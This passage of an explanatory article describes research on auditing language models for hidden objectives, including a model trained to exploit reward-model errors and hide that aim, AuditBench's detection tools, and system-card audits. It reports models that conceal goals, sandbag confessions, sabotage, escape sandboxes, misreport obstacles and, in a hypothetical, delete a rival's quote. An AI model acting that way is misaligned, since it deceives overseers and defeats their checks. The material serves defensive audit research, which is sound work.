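The researchers used the five held-out errors to check whether the model had a general aim of pleasing reward models or had only learned 47 separate habits, such as putting chocolate in omelettes. If it had only learned habits, there would be no objective for the auditors to find. The model exploited the five errors even though it had only read about them and had never been trained to exploit them, which a general aim would explain better than separate habits. Chocolate in omelettes and odd variable names have nothing in common except that the model had read that reward models like both, so that belief is the most likely common cause.

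Another possible explanation is that the model was copying the AI systems it had read about, without aiming at a score. A further test, using preferences that weren't in the documents, makes this less likely. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. Sometimes the preference belonged to reward models and sometimes to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that training made the Haiku model favour the reward models' preferences over other people's by an extra 11 percentage points. The effect is modest, but we wouldn't expect it if the model had only learned a list of habits or copied particular behaviours.

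### The blind game

A strict information barrier separated the group that trained the model from the auditing teams. The training group gave the teams the model and let them investigate freely. It then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of the other behaviours with that cause. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and list those errors.

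According to VentureBeat, three of the teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth had only API access, so it could only send the model text and read the replies. The first three teams all gave the correct explanation and identified the 52 errors, but the fourth failed to diagnose the problem. On the fastest team, a single researcher found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes. Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, described audits of this kind as a few days' work for a team.

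All three winning teams made their breakthrough when they found those documents, which were a very small part of the data. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it had learned about errors in reward models. Asking worked because the model could still recite these facts, even though it had learned to hide the motives based on them.

Anthropic considers access to the training data crucial, since the only team without it was the only one that lost. But that team also lacked the weights, so we can't tell from the game how much each kind of access mattered. The teams may also have differed in skill. In a forum discussion of the work, one reader doubted that the fourth team was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams.

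An AI investigator can play the game repeatedly because it starts each run without knowing the answer, which people can't do once they have learned it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs. It often fixated on an early idea, and the success rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings. Both the data search and the tools for inspecting the model's internal activity were important to its success, which suggests that the fourth human team was at a disadvantage without them. These results may overstate the investigator's ability, because the researchers also used this game while developing it.

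### Asking questions and searching the data

The teams started by talking to the model and listing its many odd habits. They also asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Another technique was to write the opening of the model's answer as a private note to itself about what not to mention, then let the model continue. Sometimes the model wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

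An auditor can use an answer like that to decide what to search for in the training data. Searching for exact words works only if the auditor already knows the words. Semantic search converts the query and each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. An auditor can search for "AI systems with unintended behaviour" and find a paper that never uses the phrase.

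### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's internal activity. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection:

$$x\;\approx\;b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad f_i\ge 0$$

Here x is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at one word, b is a constant, d_i is the fixed pattern for feature i, and f_i is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping the f_i sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages in which it is most active. If the passages are all about cooking, the feature probably represents cooking. The researcher can also set f_i to zero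 or increase it and see how the model's answer changes.

The fastest team gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training passages about errors in reward models, which led the team to the documents.

The team's success is poor evidence that the autoencoder can reveal what a model is hiding. The researchers were astonished at first, because they seemed to have extracted something the model had learned but would not reveal. But semantic search with the same sentence found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the autoencoder may have been matching them by subject. The researchers found better evidence when they started from something the model did.

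### From an omelette to a cause

In a follow-up study, the researchers, who already knew the objective, investigated why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Asking the model helped little. When asked why it had added chocolate to sushi, for instance, it gave a vague explanation about depth of flavour. That could have been true, since a model that simply tended to produce odd recipes would give the same explanation.

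Searching the training data with the omelette recipe turned up only more recipes. The sparse autoencoder showed that, while the model was writing the recipe, the active features included ones for cooking, as expected, and ones for errors in reward models. A fondness for chocolate wouldn't explain the reward-model features. They suggested instead that the model added chocolate because it had learned that reward models score it highly.

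The researchers tested this by switching the reward-model features on and off, and found that the features caused the model to add chocolate. This is much stronger evidence than the features' activity alone, since a feature can be active during a behaviour without affecting it. The result also connects the behaviour to particular training documents, which the search for recipes had failed to do.

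An auditor who had got this far could use the documents to predict the model's other behaviour. One of the errors, for example, is that reward models give higher scores to answers about sport that ask which teams the user supports. If the model asks this even when the user only wants the diameter of a basketball, the auditor has correctly predicted behaviour unrelated to food. The held-out errors make particularly good tests because the model was never trained to exploit them.

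If the pump assistant recommended Arden and cited delivery times, an auditor using the same method would check which features were active as it wrote the name. If one of them is most active on passages about sales commissions, and turning it off makes the assistant choose Arden and Bexley equally often, delivery times were probably not the real reason for the recommendation.

### Writing the user's part

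Auditors who can't look inside a model may still be able to get it to write the user's part of a conversation. A chatbot's underlying model continues text, and the chat software adds markers that show whose turn it is. Normally the model writes only the assistant's part. In user-role sampling, the auditor supplies the marker that opens the user's turn and lets the model write the user's next question.

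The idea is that the assistant and the simulated user draw on the same knowledge, but the model has learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans." In one conversation, it eventually asked the assistant directly about the real cause of the assistant's behaviour.

However, only 1.2 per cent of samples in the user's role revealed anything about the errors in reward models. In a related method, the researchers removed the chat format and asked the model to complete a passage that described an assistant behaving strangely and stopped just before the explanation. This revealed information about the errors in 11.4 per cent of samples. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples in the user's role to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing answer, but only about 25 with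 the narrated passage. The auditor would also have to recognise the revealing answer among the others.

Even these rates may be too optimistic. The model was trained on many documents stating that AI systems exploit errors in reward models, which may have made it easier for the model to state the objective in any role. One of the Anthropic researchers said in the forum discussion that the model revealed information about the errors in 2.4 per cent of samples even when given no prompt. He called this an artefact of the training and expected a rate of about zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data.

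### The open replication

Outsiders couldn't examine Anthropic's test model, so in December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues released a version built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, together with its training data. They used the original documents about the 52 errors but a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, to teach the model to exploit them. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Here the preferred answer was the one that exploited more errors.

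| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Errors trained on and held out | 47 and 5 | 46 and 5 |
| Exploited the held-out errors | Yes | Yes |
| Extra response to new preferences of reward models | Rose by 11 points | Rose slightly, possibly by chance |
| Revealing answers in the user's role | 1.2% | Near zero |
| Revealing answers in a narrated passage | 11.4% | Near zero |
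| Teams played a blind game | Yes | No |

The replication's counts add up to 51, probably because they leave out the penalty for admissions, an error the researchers used separately to train concealment.

The main result held up, since the new model also exploited the held-out errors, which it had never practised. But this depended on the training method. Compared with a model that had only read the documents, a copy trained to imitate the high-scoring answers exploited the practised errors more but the held-out ones less. The researchers suggest that the software that removed examples involving the held-out errors may have missed some in which an error was possible but the answer didn't exploit it. Imitating these would teach the model not to exploit those errors. Preference optimisation avoids this because neither answer in a pair exploits the held-out error. Two models that behave the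 same on the practised errors can therefore differ in whether they have learned a general objective.

The evidence for a general objective is weaker in the replication, though. The Llama model responded only slightly more to new preferences of reward models than to those of people, and the difference could have been due to chance. The model may have learned to exploit the errors described in its documents without acquiring a general objective of pleasing reward models.

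Before the concealment training, an automated interrogator could often get the model to confess. Afterwards, the confession rate was close to zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret or could write the start of the model's answers. The user's role and the narrated passage also produced no revealing answers in 100 samples each. For the user's role, this doesn't establish a difference, because at the original rate of 1.2 per cent, 100 samples would contain no revealing answer about 30 per cent of the time. For the narrated passage, the corresponding chance is less than one in 100,000, so the difference is real.

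The researchers still found a clue inside the model, using a public sparse autoencoder that, unlike the one in the original audit, had never been trained on the documents about reward models. One of the 20 most active features became active when the model exploited very different errors, such as quoting a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents themselves. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms as well as machine learning. An auditor who didn't know the answer might therefore have labelled it "technical writing" and not investigated it further. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team to win.

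A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, used a public autoencoder to compare answers in which an open test model concealed its behaviour with answers in which it confessed. It found 43 features that differed reliably after allowing for the large number of comparisons. The differences appeared when measured over the model's own answers, but not over the whole conversation. Some of these features reflected wording patterns that predated the deceptive training, so they might indicate an evasive style that an honest model could share.

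### What carries over to real models

The biggest doubt is whether real hidden goals leave such convenient evidence. All the winners found documents that spelled out the objective, and Anthropic says auditors can't expect to find such documents for a real model. A model may instead learn a goal from its rewards. If the pump assistant learned to favour Arden because raters liked familiar brands, there might be no mention of this in its training documents. The auditor would have to look for a pattern in thousands of ratings, and semantic search for "bias towards Arden" wouldn't find it.

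Planting an objective through documents may also make it easier to find by other means. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many models with hidden behaviours and found that those trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders gave their AI investigator little benefit on either kind. They also cite work by Minder and colleagues in which simple tools for examining a model's internals recovered the subject of the documents it had been trained on. Success with a document-trained model may therefore be better evidence that a method can detect recent training than that it can detect goals.

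The test model also showed its objective so constantly that anyone who asked it for a few recipes could see something was wrong, and the teams were eventually told one of the behaviours to explain. An auditor might find nothing odd to start from in a chatbot that misleads only 2 per cent of its users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained. But real models may not have been trained so thoroughly to conceal their objectives, so in that respect the game may have been harder than a real audit.

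The game also didn't test whether auditors would accuse an innocent model, because they knew from the start that this one had a problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game at Anthropic that included innocent models. The researchers gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work, and he classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur at over 97 per cent for each of those three and under 50 per cent for each of the other two. The automated part of the audit flagged only one saboteur by itself, and he found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," one of them continued with a statement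 that it planned to sabotage Anthropic, though the auditor didn't find this during the game.

A more practical limit is access. Outside auditors, like the fourth team, can often talk to the model but can't see its weights or training data. Some services also don't allow text outside the usual chat format, so an auditor can't have the model write in the user's role. The three successes show what a developer might find in its own model, or what an outsider might find with the developer's full cooperation.

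Marks suggested to VentureBeat that a developer could give a new model to people known to be good at finding hidden goals, and that it would be some assurance if they found none. The amount of assurance depends on how often they would find a hidden goal if there was one. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that its model has a hidden goal, and the audit never reports a hidden goal in a model without one. If the audit finds 95 per cent of hidden goals, a clean report should reduce the suspicion to about 0.6 per cent. If it finds only 42 per cent, as the combined AI investigators did, the suspicion should fall to about 6 per cent, and at the single investigator's 13 per cent, to about 9 per cent. These rates come from a planted objective, so a clean report on a real model would give less assurance if real goals are harder to find.

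## Choosing audit tools and reading their results

An auditor can't judge from success with one test model how often a tool would find other hidden goals. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to measure this. It has 56 test models, with 14 hidden behaviours between them, and an AI investigator agent that examines each model. The agent starts every run afresh, like the AI investigator in Anthropic's original game, so researchers can change one tool at a time and see whether the agent finds more.

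### The 56 models

Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as flattering everybody, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but behaves normally with everyone else. Several models influence people indirectly by steering conversations towards emotional attachment, slipping self-promotion into summaries, or leaning slightly towards Russia's interests when discussing policy.

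Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and had it play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4. They trained two versions of the model to show each behaviour. They trained the first on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the second on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

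Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote them to conceal the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the test model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), it also learned to avoid the original confessions, and it confessed less often than after supervised fine-tuning. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

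The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model, which is given the right answer, counts the run as a success if any of the ten guesses matches it. The agent made 16 runs on each audited model with each set of tools.

### How the tools work

In every run, the agent could hold an ordinary conversation with the model and write the model's system prompt. In most runs, the agent also had one of the following tools.

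With **prefilled answers**, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, as in Anthropic's original audit. An auditor of the pump assistant might begin its answer with "The real reason I recommend Arden is". The assistant may complete this sentence even if it would never have started it. But an assistant with no hidden reason would also have to complete it, so the completion alone doesn't prove that a hidden reason exists.

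**Petri** is an open-source tool from Anthropic. One language model plays the user and everything else in a simulated scenario, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 ready-made scenarios three times on each model, for up to 15 turns each. The investigator agent could read the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

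**Steering vectors.** These change the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers record the activity at the end of two contrasting texts, such as an honest answer and a deceptive one, and add the difference to the activity at every word:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a_{\text{honest}}-a_{\text{deceptive}})$$

Here h is the original activity at a word, the two a's are the recorded activities, and α sets the strength. An α that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the model incoherent. Sheshadri and colleagues used an α of 0.75 for honesty. They made a second vector by contrasting openings that tend to draw out confessions with bland ones such as "I'd be happy to help with that."

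**The logit lens.** A language model passes text through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, here layer 50 of 80, to show which token is most probable at that point. If the pump assistant is about to write "delivery" but the lens shows "commission", the auditor has a reason to investigate.

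An **activation oracle** is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and describes it in words. Its descriptions are easier to read than a list of likely tokens, but they can be wrong, so Sheshadri and colleagues queried the oracle five times about each token.

**A second model can write the prompts.** The agent gives a hint about what to explore, the second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and all the answers come back together. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for prefilled answers and for two other methods from the original audit, user-role sampling and plain-text completion.

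The agent could also read features from a sparse autoencoder. This tool, the steering vectors, the logit lens and the oracles all need access to the model's internals. The other tools need only its inputs and outputs.

### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User-role sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
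| Prefilled answers, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used the same methods as those in the fifth row, except that a second model wrote a large and varied set of prompts.

How a model acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Plain-text completion with varied prompts succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and then had supervised training against confession, and in 82.6 per cent when that training used KTO instead. Its overall success rate was 58 per cent, so it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on models that had learned from conversations. This makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may write another one when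 it continues plain text.

Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group, the document-trained models with supervised training against confession, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, the conversation-trained models with KTO. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools made the agent do worse than with chat alone, and the best improved on chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

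Access to the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest group, where it raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. It made little difference to conversation-trained models with supervised training against confession, and after KTO it lowered the success rate by three to four points. But it made a large difference with one document-trained model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. Using prefilled answers with varied prompts, it identified it in 15 runs without access to the internals.

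Nobody knows which kind of test model most resembles a commercial model with a real hidden goal, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds. An auditor of the pump assistant could reasonably start with a large set of varied prompts, which did best overall and doesn't require the weights. But if the auditor suspects the assistant learned its preference from raters' choices, the 31 per cent for conversation-trained models is a better guide than the 87 per cent.

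### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They checked whether each tool's output contained strong evidence of the behaviour and whether a language model could guess the behaviour from that output alone. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers looked through the agent's runs and found three reasons.

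The agent never tried plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill answers, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. This poor use of the tools explains much of the benefit of having a second model write the prompts.

A tool can also distract the agent from something that was working. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used them to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Its successes in identifying the model that defers to users even when they are wrong rose from 17 in 64 runs to 41, but its successes with the model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 in 64 to 37. Most of Petri's ready-made scenarios concern opportunities for serious sabotage, so they are a poor way to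 detect concern for animals. Steering towards honesty caused a worse distraction, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Finally, the agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right output only for the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

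Recognising that evidence fits a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. Someone choosing a tool should therefore ask for results from complete audits by auditors who don't know the answer. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Every tool described so far depends on finding a prompt that brings out the behaviour or a confession. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to avoid that search. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and see how easily it picks up the behaviour. They reason that a model which already has the behaviour in some circumstances needs only a small change to show it everywhere, whereas a model without it has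 to learn it from the beginning.

Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the behaviour to almost any model and so hide the difference. Kane and colleagues therefore let training adjust only a random fraction p of the weights that it would normally adjust. They measure how much of the behaviour the model still learns with the ratio

$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

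A score measures how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour on new prompts. The auditor compares R with its value for a similar model without the behaviour, or for behaviours that nobody suspects in the same model. The auditor has to try several values of p, because none of the trained models learn the behaviour being tested if p is too small, and all of them do if it is too large.

In Kane and colleagues' first experiment, five small models misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users of obvious dangers. Each model had a control that had gone through similar training but always behaved well. None of the ten kinds of prefilled answer and non-assistant role distinguished the models from their controls. When the researchers trained 5 per cent of the weights, every misbehaving model learned general misbehaviour faster than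 its control did. The examples used in this training never mentioned the absence of review, so an auditor wouldn't have needed to know what triggered the behaviour.

They then turned to AuditBench, using versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, that had been trained on conversations and with KTO. They decided before the experiment that a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Only 7 of the 13 models they screened passed. The six that failed included those meant to flatter, to defer to users, to promote themselves and to favour Russia, which are among the behaviours most relevant to indirect influence. When a tool finds nothing in a test model, the reason may be that the model hardly shows its planted behaviour.

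The method distinguished all seven remaining models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when training adjusted 10 to 20 per cent of the weights. The 200 training examples for each model showed a behaviour related to the planted one. For the model that protects animals, they showed an assistant replacing the meat in people's recipes. The controls were weaker than in the first experiment, because the original Qwen3-14B had none of the AuditBench training. That training could have made the models easier to change in general, which would account for some of the difference.

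Kane and colleagues also tested two models with unwanted behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it couldn't have run. With 5 per cent of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in the model. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B can express apparent distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so with fewer trained weights than two other companies' models needed.

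To use this method on the pump assistant, an auditor would write a few hundred examples of an adviser blatantly pushing one brand, and train both the assistant and a comparable model on them. The result would not show when the assistant favours a brand or why. The method also can't reveal a behaviour the auditor hasn't thought of, since someone has to write the examples. Kane and colleagues don't know how often it misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

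### Questioning a student of the model

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, train a second model instead. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". If the teacher has a hidden behaviour and has learned to conceal it, the student may pick up the behaviour before it picks up the concealment, and the auditor can question the student. They tested this on the 14 AuditBench models that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confession:

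1. The teacher answers ordinary questions from a public collection that has nothing to do with its hidden behaviour.
2. The student, the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, learns from these answers. It learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to the 20 likeliest tokens at each point, which carry more information than the words alone.
3. The researchers ask the student 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other AI assistants, four times each. They repeat this at many stages of training and keep the highest confession rate.

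With a neutral system prompt, the teachers described their hidden behaviour in 4 per cent of answers and the students in 16 per cent. The rates rose to 7 per cent for teachers and 40 per cent for students when the prompt encouraged honesty, and to 22 and 65 per cent when it asked directly about hidden behaviour. The judge that scored these answers had been told what the behaviour was. The researchers also gave three randomly chosen answers to a language model that hadn't been told, and it identified at least the general topic in 38 per cent of cases for the teachers and 78 per cent for the students.

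The student doesn't seem to learn about the behaviour from examples of it. Removing every answer that showed the behaviour from the training data didn't significantly change the confession rates. The clearest case is the model that grows more excitable as a conversation goes on. The training data contained only single answers, which couldn't show the change, but its students still described the behaviour in over 80 per cent of answers to the direct prompt. Researchers call this subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. It works best when the teacher and student started as the same model.

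A confession is only useful as evidence if a model without the hidden goal wouldn't make it. Prasanna and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the student "confessed" in at most 1.5 per cent of answers. For the other two, making users emotionally attached and promoting itself, the rate was 16.5 per cent. When pressed to name a goal, the model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer, and it had done this even before the distillation. Students whose teachers did have these two behaviours confessed at rates of 100 and 97 per cent, so comparing the rates still separates them from the student whose teacher had none. But an auditor who questioned a pump assistant with no hidden goal only a few times might well be told that its secret purpose was to sell more pumps. The auditor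 should put the same questions to a similar model without the suspected goal and compare the rates.

The method did much worse in two other settings. A smaller student, Llama 3.1 8B, confessed in 18 per cent of answers to the direct prompt, less often than the teachers did. Students of KTO-trained teachers confessed in only 7 per cent, though this was more than their teachers' 0.3 per cent. Prasanna and colleagues think that KTO may have damaged the models' knowledge of their own behaviour, as well as making them better at hiding it. Some of these teachers also behaved strangely. One of them, asked to name a film set in a wasteland, drifted into a discussion of capitalist AI systems. AuditBench's hardest models may therefore be hard to audit partly for reasons that wouldn't apply to a capable model with a real secret.

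A developer would get the best results by using as the student a version of the suspect model from before the reinforcement learning that may have given it the goal. Outsiders rarely have access to such a version, and that version may itself be capable enough to conceal things. Prasanna and colleagues also note that their teacher models hide their behaviour because they were trained to, not as a strategy. It is unknown whether the method would work on a model that plans its concealment.

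### What a positive or negative result means

Suppose again that a developer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that its model has a hidden goal, but that its audit sometimes accuses an innocent model. The audit detects 58 per cent of hidden goals, the best rate in AuditBench, and wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of innocent models. The 5 per cent is an assumption, since every AuditBench model has something to find. Out of 1,000 models in this position, we would expect:

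| | Audit reports a goal | Audit reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| No hidden goal | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 models with a positive result, 58 have a hidden goal, so a positive result raises the probability from 10 to about 56 per cent. Of the 897 with a negative result, 42 have one, so a negative result lowers it to about 5 per cent. In symbols, if q is the initial probability, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

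$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)f}$$

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal here because innocent models are much more common than models with hidden goals. If the rate were 1 per cent, a model that tested positive would have an 87 per cent chance of having a hidden goal, but at 20 per cent that chance would fall to 24 per cent.

AuditBench counts a run as successful if one of the agent's ten guesses is right, so the 58 per cent isn't a true detection rate. The judge can pick out the right guess because it has the answer, which an auditor of a real model would not have. The agent also has to make ten guesses about every model, including those with no hidden goal. Suppose that each guess about such a model has a 5 per cent chance of looking convincing enough to report. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per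 cent. With that false-alarm rate, a positive result would raise the probability of a hidden goal only from 10 to 14 per cent.

The rate is also an average over very different behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found the concern for animals in almost every run and some other behaviours in almost none, so repeating the audit might not catch what it missed the first time. Some guesses that AuditBench counts as wrong may also be true, because Llama had faults before anyone planted a new one.

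The auditor should therefore treat the agent's list as a set of hypotheses and test each one separately. To test whether the pump assistant favours well-known brands, for example, the auditor can write a hundred new requests, swap the brand names in half of them, and compare the results with those from another model. Suppose this second test confirms 90 per cent of real goals and 5 per cent of false alarms. Of the 103 models that tested positive in the table, about 54 would test positive again, and 52 of those (96 per cent) would have a hidden goal. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. They probably aren't if both tests rely on similar prompts, which is one reason to use methods that are very different from prompting, such as limited-parameter fine-tuning.

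### Audits of released models

AI companies publish their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's main test for unwanted behaviour combines several of the tools above. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, an investigator model conducts 2,300 sessions with each new model, based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. The investigator can play the user, invent tool results, prefill answers, sample from roles other than the assistant's, and go back to try a different approach. A separate model then scores the behaviour on about 30 scales.

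These scores are useful for comparing models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The scores are less suited to finding a goal that nobody has thought of, because rare misbehaviour hardly changes an average.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic supplemented the automated audit with reports from staff who had tried the model, automated monitoring of its use inside the company, and a review of the training data. In another system card, Anthropic describes comparing the internals of different models and repeating the audit while using steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested.

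Evidence from outside the audit has changed Anthropic's conclusions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that four models had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission, after an outside partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The estimate was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

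Tests aimed at one known problem can show clear progress. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be completed without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside it in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real use.

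OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, were mixed too. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These omissions matter to anyone who relies on such reports, whatever the reason for them. The finding shows how often the models leave things out, but an investigator would still need the tests for goals and intentions to tell whether they do it to look successful.

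Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines an audit with other evidence, much as the base-rate calculation does. Its argument that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" has four parts. Three are reasons to expect little misalignment before looking at the audit: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to produce misaligned models through training, and how the company trained the new models. The fourth is the alignment assessment itself. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

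Outsiders have had limited means of checking this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Later reviewers may get more access under terms Anthropic has since announced.

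Using AI models as investigators and judges can also make audit results less reliable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, points out that most of the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so they may agree because they share the same assumptions. A judge that doesn't count a certain kind of flattery as sycophancy will give a low sycophancy score to a model that flatters in that way. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has told investors that AI systems assigned to assess other models have sometimes misbehaved. A developer can reduce the problem by having people and other companies' models score a sample of the same conversations, and by including test models with known behaviours to measure how many of those behaviours the judge misses.

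## Inferring motives from an agent's records

An audit can show that a model did something alarming without showing why. Suppose the pump assistant can now manage files, and its log shows that it deleted Bexley's quote an hour before the finance director compared the two suppliers. Depending on the cause, the company might need to retrain the assistant, rewrite an instruction or just rename a file. To find the cause, an investigator can read the log, the assistant's instructions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. An investigator with access to the model can also rerun the episode with one condition changed.

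### Six explanations for one action

At least six explanations could fit the deletion. Each makes a prediction about what will happen if the investigator changes a particular condition.

| Explanation | Condition to change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goal: the assistant aims to get Arden the sale | Give it unrelated tasks in which it could also help Arden | It finds ways to help Arden there too |
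| Means to the assigned task: it had to get the folder below a size limit | Remove the limit | It keeps the quote |
| Ambiguous instructions: "tidy the folder" seemed to allow deletion | State that every quote must stay | It keeps the quote |
| Role-play: the system prompt casts it as a ruthless salesman | Remove the character but keep the facts | It keeps the quote |
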